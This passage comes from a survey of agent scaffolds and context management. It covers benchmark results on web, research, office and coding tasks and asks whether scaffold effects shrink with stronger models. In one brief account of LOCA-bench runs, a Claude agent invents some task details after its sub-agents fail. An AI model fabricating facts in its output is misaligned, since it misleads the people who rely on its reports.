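The difference in price can be much smaller. With prefix caching, model providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it is the same as in a recent call. Vardanyan gives GPT-5.1's prices as $1.25 per million uncached tokens and $0.13 per million cached tokens. At those prices, full replay costs $2.63 without caching and about $0.50 with it, because each call repeats the previous prompt and adds one page to the end.

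The five-page window costs about $1.01, twice as much as full replay. Dropping the oldest page changes the start of the prompt, so the provider can't reuse its cache for what follows and has to process it again. Showing only the current page still costs least, at $0.25. Caching therefore weakens the financial case for cutting the history, but it doesn't remove limits on prompt length or help models that handle long prompts badly.

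In Vardanyan's test of his own compression method, the full history reached about 43,000 tokens after 15 actions, while the compressed one levelled off at around 12,600. The pages in that test must have been short, because fifteen pages of 10,000 tokens would have come to 150,000. He gives no success rates for the two versions, so it's unclear whether the compressed history lost something the agent needed.

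### Nine earlier pages on WorkArena

Enomoto and colleagues measured accuracy on WorkArena L1 with nine model settings, varying how many earlier pages the prompt included. They represented every page as an accessibility tree. The last column shows the results when the prompt included only the changes from nine earlier steps.

| Model setting | No earlier pages | Four | Nine | Nine, changes only |
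|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high effort | 55.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.1, low effort | 49.1% | 53.0% | 50.9% | 53.3% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 39.7% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, large thinking budget | 45.5% | 48.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, small thinking budget | 28.5% | 39.4% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 46.7% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 46.4% |
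| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 33.6% | 37.6% | 40.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 46.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 20.0% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.2% |

Keeping nine earlier pages raised the score at all nine settings, by 1.8 to 10.9 points and by 4.3 on average. Most of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise individually, since the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to four points. The exception is Gemini's 10.9-point gain with the small thinking budget. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern, because if the earlier pages made no difference, all nine scores would rise only about once in 500 tries.

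Showing only the changes did about as well as showing full pages, with an average gain of 3.7 points. For GPT-5.1 at high effort, each step took 6,720 tokens with no history, 13,670 with the changes and 39,011 with nine full pages, so the changes added about a fifth as many tokens as the full pages. Showing four full pages gave an average gain of 3.8 points, so most of the benefit comes from the last few steps.

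Keeping nine earlier pages helped all of these models, whereas full HTML helped some and hurt others. This suggests that a developer can add some history without first checking whether it suits the model.

Enomoto and colleagues investigated why history helps by counting how often an agent exactly repeated its previous action. Agents that repeated themselves less completed more tasks, and adding history tended to reduce repetition, especially when the model did little reasoning. An agent that cannot see its last step may well press the same button again. But repetition could also be a result of failure rather than its cause, since an agent stuck for some other reason will repeat itself too.

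The tasks had a limit of 15 steps, so nine earlier pages covered most of a run. The experiment also did not combine history with HTML, the format that had given the strongest models their best scores. Ten pages of HTML at about 57,000 tokens each would total more than half a million tokens per call.

### When the record is wrong

An older experiment seems to contradict these results. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, with and without a "memory" module. This module held the model's earlier thoughts and actions in the same task, which we call history here.

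| Model | Success with history | Success without | Required steps reached with history | Required steps reached without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5% | 19.2% | 40.2% | 43.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 17.3% | 17.3% | 37.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4 | 23.1% | 20.9% | 48.8% | 48.6% |

GPT-3.5's success rate was 2.7 points higher without its history, but that is only about three tasks, and its score with history had a standard deviation of two points across three runs. Switching the same agent from Chrome to Firefox raised its success rate by 3.7 points, more than removing the history did. On a finer measure, the share of required steps reached, the two weaker models did 3.3 and 5.1 points better without history. This is moderate evidence that history sometimes hurt the models of that time.

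Pan and colleagues describe how a model can write a correct plan but fail to carry it out. At the next step, it reads the plan in its history and assumes it has already taken the action. GPT-4o made the same mistake when it ordered one laptop instead of six.

The two experiments may disagree because they kept different kinds of history. The WebCanvas agent kept a record of the model's thoughts and actions, while Enomoto and colleagues added the pages that followed, which show whether an action worked. The models are also more than a year apart, so this explanation is a guess. It suggests a reason for Vardanyan's extra field, which makes the model judge its last action against the new page before writing the next note.

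### Why research agents give up

Web research produces much longer histories. BrowseComp, a common benchmark for it, asks questions whose short answers are very hard to find. Agents on such benchmarks usually search and read instead of clicking through sites, so the results may not apply to filling in forms or placing orders.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how these agents fail as the history grows in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. Agents often gave up, or offered an answer they openly doubted, long before the prompt reached the model's limit. With full replay, Qwen3.5-397B ended 53.4% of its BrowseComp runs this way, after an average of 22 calls to its search and reading tools. It often quit on questions it answered correctly in other runs.

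Agents were more likely to quit when the history contained more failed attempts, even among histories of similar length. Telling them up to twice to carry on hardly helped, as the share of Qwen3.5 runs that ended in quitting fell from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Removing the failed attempts worked much better. Xia and colleagues compared seven ways of managing the agent's history on 100 BrowseComp questions, with five runs of each and a limit of 100 turns.

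| Method | Qwen3.5 | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | 35.0% | 22 | 33.8% | 28 |
| Summary at a set length | 46.6% | 58 | 49.0% | 63 |
| Summary every ten turns | 46.6% | 54 | 44.0% | 65 |
| Summary when the agent struggles | 45.8% | 53 | 46.8% | 59 |
| Delete all results but the last | 44.6% | 41 | 46.0% | 46 |
| Keep results from the last three turns | 43.8% | 41 | 42.0% | 50 |
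| Last three turns, plus summaries | 48.2% | 47 | 44.6% | 50 |
| Sub-agents that report back | 54.0% | 57 | 44.0% | 66 |

In the last method, the main agent gives part of the search to a sub-agent and receives only a summary of the outcome, so the sub-agent's failed attempts never enter the main agent's history.

Every other method beat full replay by at least eight points on BrowseComp. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 were only 1.2 points apart with full replay, while the best method added 19.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 15.2 for GLM-4.7. For a developer choosing between these two models, how the agent handles its history matters far more than which model it uses. A much weaker or stronger model would change that comparison.

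### More searching, or better use of it

The agents with managed histories also made more tool calls, in most cases about twice as many as with full replay. Xia and colleagues conclude that the methods work by keeping the agent searching. But more runs also reach the turn limit with no answer. With sub-agents, 30.4% of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp runs did so, compared with none under full replay.

If the gain comes from extra searching, running the plain agent several times might do as well. To test this, Xia and colleagues discarded the plain agent's runs that gave up or expressed doubt, took a majority vote among the rest, and compared the approaches at equal numbers of tool calls. The best way of managing history still did better on BrowseComp and on BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. On xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often, the plain agent did as well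 or better.

*CoMem* (2026) indirectly supports the same explanation. It uses a small trained model to compress the history, and it raised GLM-4.7's score on BrowseComp from 28.1% to 32.0%. That 3.9-point gain is much smaller than the 15.2 points Xia and colleagues obtained with the same model. CoMem's agents had to stop after 30 to 50 steps, which left less room for extra searching, though the methods and questions also differed.

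Gains are also smaller on harder questions. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 14.0 points on BrowseComp when the scaffold cleared the history as it neared the length limit and checked each answer before submitting it. On LoHoSearch's own questions, which need longer searches, the same two steps added 6.8 points, bringing the score to only 16.8%. Part of both gains may come from checking answers rather than clearing the history.

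Clearing all earlier steps is crude but works surprisingly well. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), an agent gained 10.6 points on BrowseComp by deleting all its past tool calls when its context reached a set length and starting again from the original question. An agent that has committed to a bad search plan may benefit from forgetting it. Letting the agent choose what to keep seems to work better, however. In *LongSeeker* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this method than with either summaries or complete clearing, for the same number of steps.

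### The best method depends on the model

Sub-agents were the best method for Qwen3.5 and among the worst for GLM-4.7. On BrowseComp, they scored 7.4 points higher than summaries at a set length for Qwen3.5 and 5.0 points lower for GLM-4.7. Averaged over all three benchmarks, they scored 5.6 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 2.9 points lower for GLM-4.7. This supports the view that the method should match the model, but only for the choice among methods, since both models gained from every method on average.

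Xia and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference in the models' ability, because the main agent has to decide when to delegate and what to ask for. But the two models differ by only 2.6 points on average under full replay, a small difference to explain the reversal. Qwen3.5 may instead have had more training in delegating. Xia and colleagues did find a similar trend with one more model.

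Very weak models may gain nothing from managing their history, because a small model that stops after a few searches has too little history to manage. *ACM* (2026) reports that differences between methods became measurable only once a model could sustain long runs on hard tasks.

### Context tools that get in the way

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested history management on office work, with tools for email, calendars, spreadsheets and databases instead of a browser. It kept each task the same and varied how much information the agent had to look through. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of information, 34.0% with 128,000 and 14.7% with 256,000.

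At 128,000 tokens, Claude's score fell from 34.0% to 26.7% when it ran inside the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's framework for building agents, which includes automatic summaries and sub-agents. With only 75 tasks at each length, this 7.3-point drop is about one standard error and could be chance.

The recorded runs show a plausible cause. On some tasks, Claude launched many sub-agents to gather information about a course but did not give them the tools to do it. They came back with nothing, so Claude had to start again with a longer history, and it eventually invented some of the details. The problem there was delegation, so the result is weak evidence about whether summaries help or hurt.

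Zeng and colleagues tested separate methods with three other models at the same length.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Delete old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Delete old reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Summarise | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Tell the model how much room is left | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Let the model save notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
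| Let the model call tools from a program | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

They conclude that stronger models make better use of these methods, since saved notes and the running count of remaining room helped Gemini and GPT-5.2 but hurt DeepSeek. The evidence for DeepSeek is thin, because it lost only two and five tasks.

Calling tools from a program did best or nearly best for all three models. It also raised Claude's score to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version. The program reads the long results, and only its final output enters the prompt. This leaves the scaffold less history to prune, which may also partly explain why Webwright succeeds with a terminal.

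Summaries made little difference here, although they added 10 to 15 points on BrowseComp. The tasks may explain this. A failed search is mostly useless afterwards, but an agent compiling an exam timetable needs every exact date, and a summary can omit one.

### Routines from earlier tasks

The memory described so far is lost when the task ends. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a system that works in a loop and was one of the first to carry lessons from one web task to the next.

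1. The agent attempts a task, and a language model judges whether it succeeded.
2. If so, a model extracts reusable routines from the run. It replaces the details with placeholders, so that "dry cat food" becomes "{product-name}".
3. The scaffold adds the routines to the prompt for all later tasks on that website.

Later routines can build on earlier ones. On the map site, the agent first learned to find a place by name and then used those steps in a routine for finding a place's zip code.

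With GPT-4, the agent completed 35.5% of WebArena tasks. A BrowserGym agent completed 15.0% when it read only accessibility trees, and 23.5% when it also read HTML. The 15.0% result is the fairer comparison because this agent also read only accessibility trees, so the gain is 20.5 points.

WebArena suits this method because groups of its tasks share a template, so a routine from one task often solves the next almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested it on a subset with one task from each group. The gain on that subset was 12.7 points (33.2% against 20.5%), nearly three standard errors. So the routines transferred to different tasks, although near-duplicates seem to have produced part of the larger gain.

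### Lessons from failures as well

Wang and colleagues used only successful runs. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses failed ones, and stores advice instead of fixed steps. After each task, the model judges its own run and writes up to three short lessons about what worked or what went wrong. For a new task, the scaffold finds the most similar earlier task and adds its lessons to the prompt.

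In one example, the agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the latest date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 684 WebArena tasks, leaving out the map site. They also reran Agent Workflow Memory with the same models.

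| Model | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank gained 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 points. The first two gains are about three standard errors and the last is under two. ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task than the agent without memory, including the tokens used to judge runs and write lessons.

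In a rerun with newer models, Agent Workflow Memory raised scores by at most 3.6 points and lowered Claude's by 0.9, all within the noise. The original gain with GPT-4 was 20.5 points. The gain may have shrunk because newer models can already carry out most of the routines without being shown them, but the rerun also changed the method. It gave the model only the routines from the most similar earlier task, whereas the original agent received all the routines for the site.

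### What persistent memory needs

Both systems start with an empty memory and need earlier tasks that resemble the current one. On WebArena's map site, Agent Workflow Memory improved quickly over roughly the first 40 tasks and then levelled off. An office worker might give an agent 40 tasks on a company system within days, but few people ask an agent to do that many on an unfamiliar shop's website. WebChallenger avoids the wait by exploring the site in advance, though this exploration takes resources too.

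They also need a judge, since nobody tells the agent whether it succeeded. ReasoningBank's judge was right 72.7% of the time on WebArena's shop. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100% and found that the agent's success rate was similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, so moderate judging errors seem tolerable.

Showing the agent more of its memory does not always help. On the same shop, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of the tasks without memory and 49.7% with lessons from one earlier task. With lessons from two, three and four tasks, the score fell to 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4%. With 187 tasks, these declines could be noise, but there is no sign that lessons from more than one task helped further. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons conflict or distract the agent.

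The benefit was also smaller on Mind2Web, whose tasks cover many more websites. ReasoningBank raised the share of correct steps there by 1.2 to 4.7 points for the two Gemini models. Neither model got every step right in more than about 5% of the tasks, with or without memory.

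## Do scaffold effects shrink as models improve?

Newer models score far higher than older ones in an unchanged scaffold, as the GenericAgent results showed, but this doesn't establish whether the choice of scaffold now matters less. Gaps between scaffolds seem to have narrowed on one kind of coding task, but they have stayed wide or grown on harder tasks. There is too little evidence on web tasks to show a trend.

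### The two predictions

Some people expect scaffold effects to shrink because they think newer models need fewer hand-built aids. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a study of machine-learning engineering agents, sums up this view as "Post-training ate the harness". Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers teach a model skills such as using tools. The study found that adding search trees or separate planners to a plain coding agent often made capable models perform worse.

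*Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that the first few tools raise the success rate quickly, while later work on the scaffold mostly improves safety and convenience. The paper presents this plateau as an intuition and does not measure it.

The opposite prediction is that stronger models can use scaffolds that are too difficult for weaker ones, as Lu and colleagues argue for Webwright's terminal. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect lasting gains, since a model that can carry out every step of a scaffold may still be unable to reproduce the whole procedure by itself. In backtracking, for example, the scaffold abandons a bad path and calls the model again from an earlier point. A larger model might learn to backtrack unaided, but a scaffold could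 then extend that model in the same way.

Three different quantities could shrink, and they need not move together:

- The range is the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold. One bad scaffold can make it large.
- The gain over a minimal scaffold is what a developer gets for building more than the basic loop.
- The value of a particular aid can fall to nothing while other aids become useful. Agent Workflow Memory's routines, for example, may help newer models much less than they helped GPT-4.

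### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

The most careful test so far is Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA tests general assistants with questions that may require searching the web, reading files or reasoning through several steps. Starace used the 53 Level 1 questions and the 86 harder Level 2 questions.

He compared three scaffolds. ReAct is the standard loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The planner-actor-rater scaffold has one model plan, carry out the plan, and judge the answer, repeating the cycle if necessary. The planner-executor scaffold has the model write one plan without using any tools, then start afresh and follow it.

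Before collecting any data, Starace registered four predictions:

1. At least one model's scores would differ by 10 points or more between scaffolds on Level 1.
2. The frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would have smaller gaps than the mid-tier ones (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).
3. Planner-actor-rater would beat ReAct on Level 2 but not on Level 1.
4. Planner-executor would do best on questions that come with files.

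Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. GAIA's official program graded the answers. To save money, Starace departed from his plan and ran the models without extended reasoning.

A software fault broke 314 runs, all with Claude models. The table leaves these out, and its gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | Level 1: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap | Level 2: ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Gap |
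|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | 48.3% | 23.4% | 25.0 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | 78.9% | 79.5% | 13.4 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 2.9 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 5.7 | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | 84.3% | 84.9% | 3.8 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

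The first prediction held easily, since Haiku's scores on Level 1 differed by 25 points.

To test the second hypothesis, Starace compared a statistical model in which a scaffold helps every language model equally with one in which its effect can vary. The model with varying effects fitted far better (χ² = 122 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001), so some language models are more sensitive to the scaffold than others. But he rejected the prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive, because Opus, the most capable Claude model, had the largest gap between scaffolds on Level 2, at 28 points.

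The evidence for this rejection is weaker than it sounds. Opus's 28-point gap has a 95% interval from 21 to 36, which includes Haiku's 26 and Sonnet's 22. The prediction also compared two groups, and their averages differ in the direction Starace expected. On Level 2, the average gap was 17 points for the three frontier models and 24 for the two mid-tier models. On Level 1, the averages were 4 and 19. These averages prove little because they cover only five models, but they don't show that more capable models are more sensitive to the scaffold.

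The 28-point gap also depends on how one treats the broken runs. The fault hit 43 of Opus's 258 attempts on Level 2 with planner-actor-rater and none with ReAct. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Starace traces the fault to runs in which the software had trimmed earlier steps from the prompt. Such runs tend to be long, so the missing attempts may have been on harder questions than average. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

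The third prediction held for the Claude models, which gained 19 to 28 points on Level 2 with planner-actor-rater. Gemini gained 5.8 points and GPT-5.5 gained 1.6, which could be due to chance. The fourth prediction failed, though only 16 questions came with documents. Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 document questions correctly with ReAct, so planning could not improve their scores.

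Haiku's large gap on Level 1 comes from planner-executor, which halved its score, while ReAct and planner-actor-rater did about equally well. Opus's gap on Level 2 comes instead from ReAct, the plain loop, doing badly. Measured as the gain over ReAct, the scaffold effect on Level 2 rises from 19 points for Haiku to 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, although these differences are also within the noise.

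### The tools changed along with the loop

ReAct gave the model a browser, while the other two scaffolds gave it a web search tool and a text editor. Most of the large gaps are therefore between scaffolds that differ in their tools as well as in how they organise the work, as Starace acknowledges. On Level 2, ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per question, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-executor. Some of that difference may come from the extra steps needed to find in a browser what a search returns at once.

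The clean comparison is between planner-actor-rater and planner-executor, which had the same tools.

| Model | Gap on Level 1 | Gap on Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.6 | 4.3 |

In this comparison, the choice of scaffold matters a great deal for the weakest model and hardly at all for Sonnet or Opus. Among the other models, only Gemini's 10.9-point difference on Level 2 stands out from the noise. This looks much more like the pattern that Starace predicted and rejected. The comparison cannot show whether more capable models gain less over a plain loop, because neither scaffold is a plain loop.

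Starace does not say how many of the 139 questions are web tasks. An attached file comes with 31 of them. The other 108 may need the web, but some may need only reasoning or calculation. The web work in GAIA is mostly finding facts, and only the ReAct agent operated a browser. The results therefore apply more to research assistants than to agents that fill in forms or cancel orders.

### Coding scores gathered in a survey

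The most often cited evidence that scaffold effects shrink as models improve comes from coding. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent 500 real bug reports, and hidden tests check whether its changes fix the bugs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) collects published scores for various models and scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds, a range of 20.0 points. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, which share a row in the paper's table, scored from 73.2% to 77.6% across three scaffolds, a range of 4.4 points.

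Neither figure isolates the effect of the scaffold, because the 73.2% score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in one scaffold and 77.6% in the other, a difference of only 0.8 points.

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a similar problem. Its lowest score is labeled 20240620, the release date of the model's first version, while the other entries that specify a version use the October 2024 update. Without that score, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, or 4.6 points. Much of the apparent narrowing may therefore come from one old entry, which probably differs from the others in both model version and scaffold.

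### How a ceiling narrows a gap

Gaps also tend to narrow as scores approach 100%, even if the scaffold helps just as much as before. An agent at 95% can gain at most 5 points. The odds ratio is a common way to adjust for this. If an agent succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio of two scaffolds is

OR = [p₂/(1 − p₂)] / [p₁/(1 − p₁)]

A scaffold that doubles the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2) raises a score of 50% to 66.7%, a gain of 16.7 points. It raises a score of 90% to 94.7%, a gain of 4.7 points.

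| Comparison | Lowest | Highest | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 | 2.28 |
| Coding, Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the June 2024 entry | 49.0% | 53.6% | 4.6 | 1.20 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 | 1.27 |
| Coding, Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 76.8% | 77.6% | 0.8 | 1.05 |
| GAIA Level 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.4% | 48.3% | 25.0 | 3.06 |
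| GAIA Level 1, Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.7% | 83.6% | 2.9 | 1.22 |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5% | 50.7% | 26.2 | 3.17 |
| GAIA Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 27.9 | 4.07 |

The ceiling explains only part of the fall from 20.0 points to 4.4. An odds ratio of 2.28 would have raised the Opus score from 73.2% to 86.2%, a gap of 13 points. Without the June 2024 entry, however, the odds ratio does not fall between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the combined Opus row. Whether the scaffold effect appears to shrink therefore depends more on which entries are included than on whether it is measured in points or odds ratios.

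On GAIA Level 1, the difference between Haiku and Opus remains after the adjustment. On Level 2, Opus's gap looks even larger in odds than in percentage points.

Odds ratios have their own weakness, since they assume that a perfect score is possible. If faulty graders make a tenth of the tasks impossible to pass, the highest possible score is 90%, and odds ratios will understate what a scaffold adds near that limit.

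### The same scaffolds with older and newer models

Comparing the same two scaffolds across different models is a better test than taking the range of scores over whichever scaffolds have published results. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with pairs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The baseline is mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines that lets the model type commands in a terminal. The table gives the gain over this baseline in points, with the odds ratio in brackets.

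| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | +9.6 (1.48) | +4.1 (1.20) | |
| OpenHands | +13.6 (1.77) | +5.5 (1.28) | |
| Listed as "Tools" | +10.4 (1.54) | +7.5 (1.42) | +5.6 (1.31) |

Every gain shrinks as the model improves, whether measured in points or odds. This is the best evidence that gains over a minimal scaffold have declined, at least for fixing bugs, though it is not conclusive. All three rows use the same mini-SWE-agent scores, so one unusually low score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make all three gains seem to fall between that model and Claude Sonnet 4. The further fall in the last row, from 7.5 to 5.6 points, is well within the noise. Even the largest fall, for OpenHands, is under two standard errors.

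Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a much fuller scaffold. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug reports, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest, a change well within the noise. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Those two scores are far below 100%, so a ceiling cannot explain why they are so close.

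One small comparison outside coding is also consistent with scaffold effects shrinking as models improve. In the customer-service test in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, had the largest difference between scaffolds, but the difference was only four tasks out of 15.

### Larger gains on harder tasks

The pattern reversed when Hu and colleagues gave the same models more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. In GitTaskBench, it must use an existing code repository to complete a practical job. On these tasks, weaker models gained little from OpenCode, and only the newest ones gained consistently. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

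Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a bug follows a fairly standard routine that a strong model can manage without help. Developers may also have trained recent models heavily on bug fixing. A larger job leaves more for the scaffold to organise. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) similarly predicts that the scaffold's effect will shrink with model size only on tasks that the larger model can represent directly.

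Even the strongest models did not benefit from every aid on the large jobs. Specialised sub-agents, such as one that tests the new program against the original, added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Compressing the history lowered their scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements the agent still needed.

Some scaffolds depend on the ability they are meant to supplement. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews each action before the agent takes it. Across the four models tested, this scaffold's advantage over an ordinary one grew with the model's ability. The weakest model replaced 66.0% of the actions it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good.

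Guo and colleagues' figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, show how the range and the matched gap can change in different directions. GPT-5's scores range over 15.7 points (33.9% to 49.6%) and those of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro over 20.8 points (59.4% to 80.2%), so the range did not shrink. But the gap between Codex CLI and Terminus 2 fell from 14.4 points with GPT-5 to 8.9 with GPT-5.2, though that fall is only about one standard error. The range can stay wide if developers keep building better scaffolds, even while the gap between any two older ones closes.

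### Equal scores on different tasks

A small gap in the average can also hide a large effect on individual tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied CORE-Bench, a coding benchmark in which an agent reproduces a scientific paper's results from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both the CORE-Agent and OpenCode scaffolds, so the scaffold effect was zero when measured the usual way, by the difference in average scores.

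Yet CORE-Agent and OpenCode got different results on 12 of the 39 tasks. Each completed 32, including six that the other failed, and both failed one. Picking the right scaffold for each task would have raised the total to 38 of 39, or 97.4%. A third scaffold, Claude Code, completed the task that both had failed.

Some of the disagreement is probably luck, since an agent may fail a task on one run and complete it on the next. If success in one scaffold were unrelated to success in the other, two agents with these scores would disagree on about 11.5 tasks. Repeated runs in each scaffold would show how much of the disagreement is random. The model's reasoning setting also differed between the two scaffolds.

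Judging by the logs, the scaffolds did seem to change how the models worked. Across the models tested, OpenCode's failures were mostly timeouts, missing software and abandoned attempts, while CORE-Agent's were mostly wrong calculations. Opus 4.5 read answers off an image of a chart in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern across the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's benchmarks, where models and scaffolds differed more in which tasks they did well on than in how well they did overall.

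CORE-Bench also has results for an older and a newer model in the same three scaffolds, but the two were released close together and their reasoning settings vary.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 89.7% | 92.3% |
| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% |
| **Range in points** | **7.7** | **17.9** |

The range more than doubled even though one score reached the maximum. With 39 tasks, the increase is suggestive at best. GPT-5.4 had a much larger gap, scoring 94.9% in Codex CLI but only 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold that gave Opus 4.6 a perfect score.

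### What there is for the web

No web study from late 2026 seems to run an old and a new model in the same two scaffolds, so nobody can yet say from a controlled test whether scaffold effects on web tasks are shrinking.

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent result. It tests agents on six imitation Russian websites for activities such as shopping, rail travel and hotel searches. The sites record what an agent does, and a program checks the record against the requirements of each of the 152 tasks. The study ran three current models in the same three scaffolds.

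| Scaffold | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 71.1% | 70.4% | 78.9% |
| OpenManus | 82.2% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| OpenHands | 57.2% | 62.5% | 45.4% |
| **Range in points** | **25.0** | **11.2** | **33.5** |

Scaffolds still matter for these models. Much of the range comes from OpenHands, which gives the model only text. Without it, the ranges are 8 to 11 points. OpenManus uses Browser Use to operate the browser and mainly changes the prompts, yet it raised Gemini's score by 11.1 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's by 11.2. That reversal is about three standard errors if the tasks are independent. The real uncertainty is larger, because 87 of the tasks are variants of others and each combination ran only once.

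DeepSeek's developers report in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that their model's abilities carry over well between coding scaffolds, and they credit the variety of tools and formats in its training data. However, the model had the widest range of the three on WebPageBench. Training on many coding scaffolds may do little to prepare a model for different ways of presenting a web page.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) also runs several models in two scaffolds, one that gives them text and another that gives them screenshots. It measures how much each combination's score drops when a website is changed, not whether newer models depend less on the scaffold.

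Older web results allow only rough comparisons. Guo and colleagues list WebArena scores for GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro in a plain BrowserGym agent and in more elaborate scaffolds. GPT-4o gained 23.2 points in WebOperator, from 31.4% to 54.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.4 points in OpAgent, from 51.2% to 71.6%. The odds ratios are 2.6 and 2.4, so the gain over a plain scaffold was only slightly smaller for the late-2025 model than for the 2024 one. But the two elaborate scaffolds differ, and OpAgent, the newer one, may be better.

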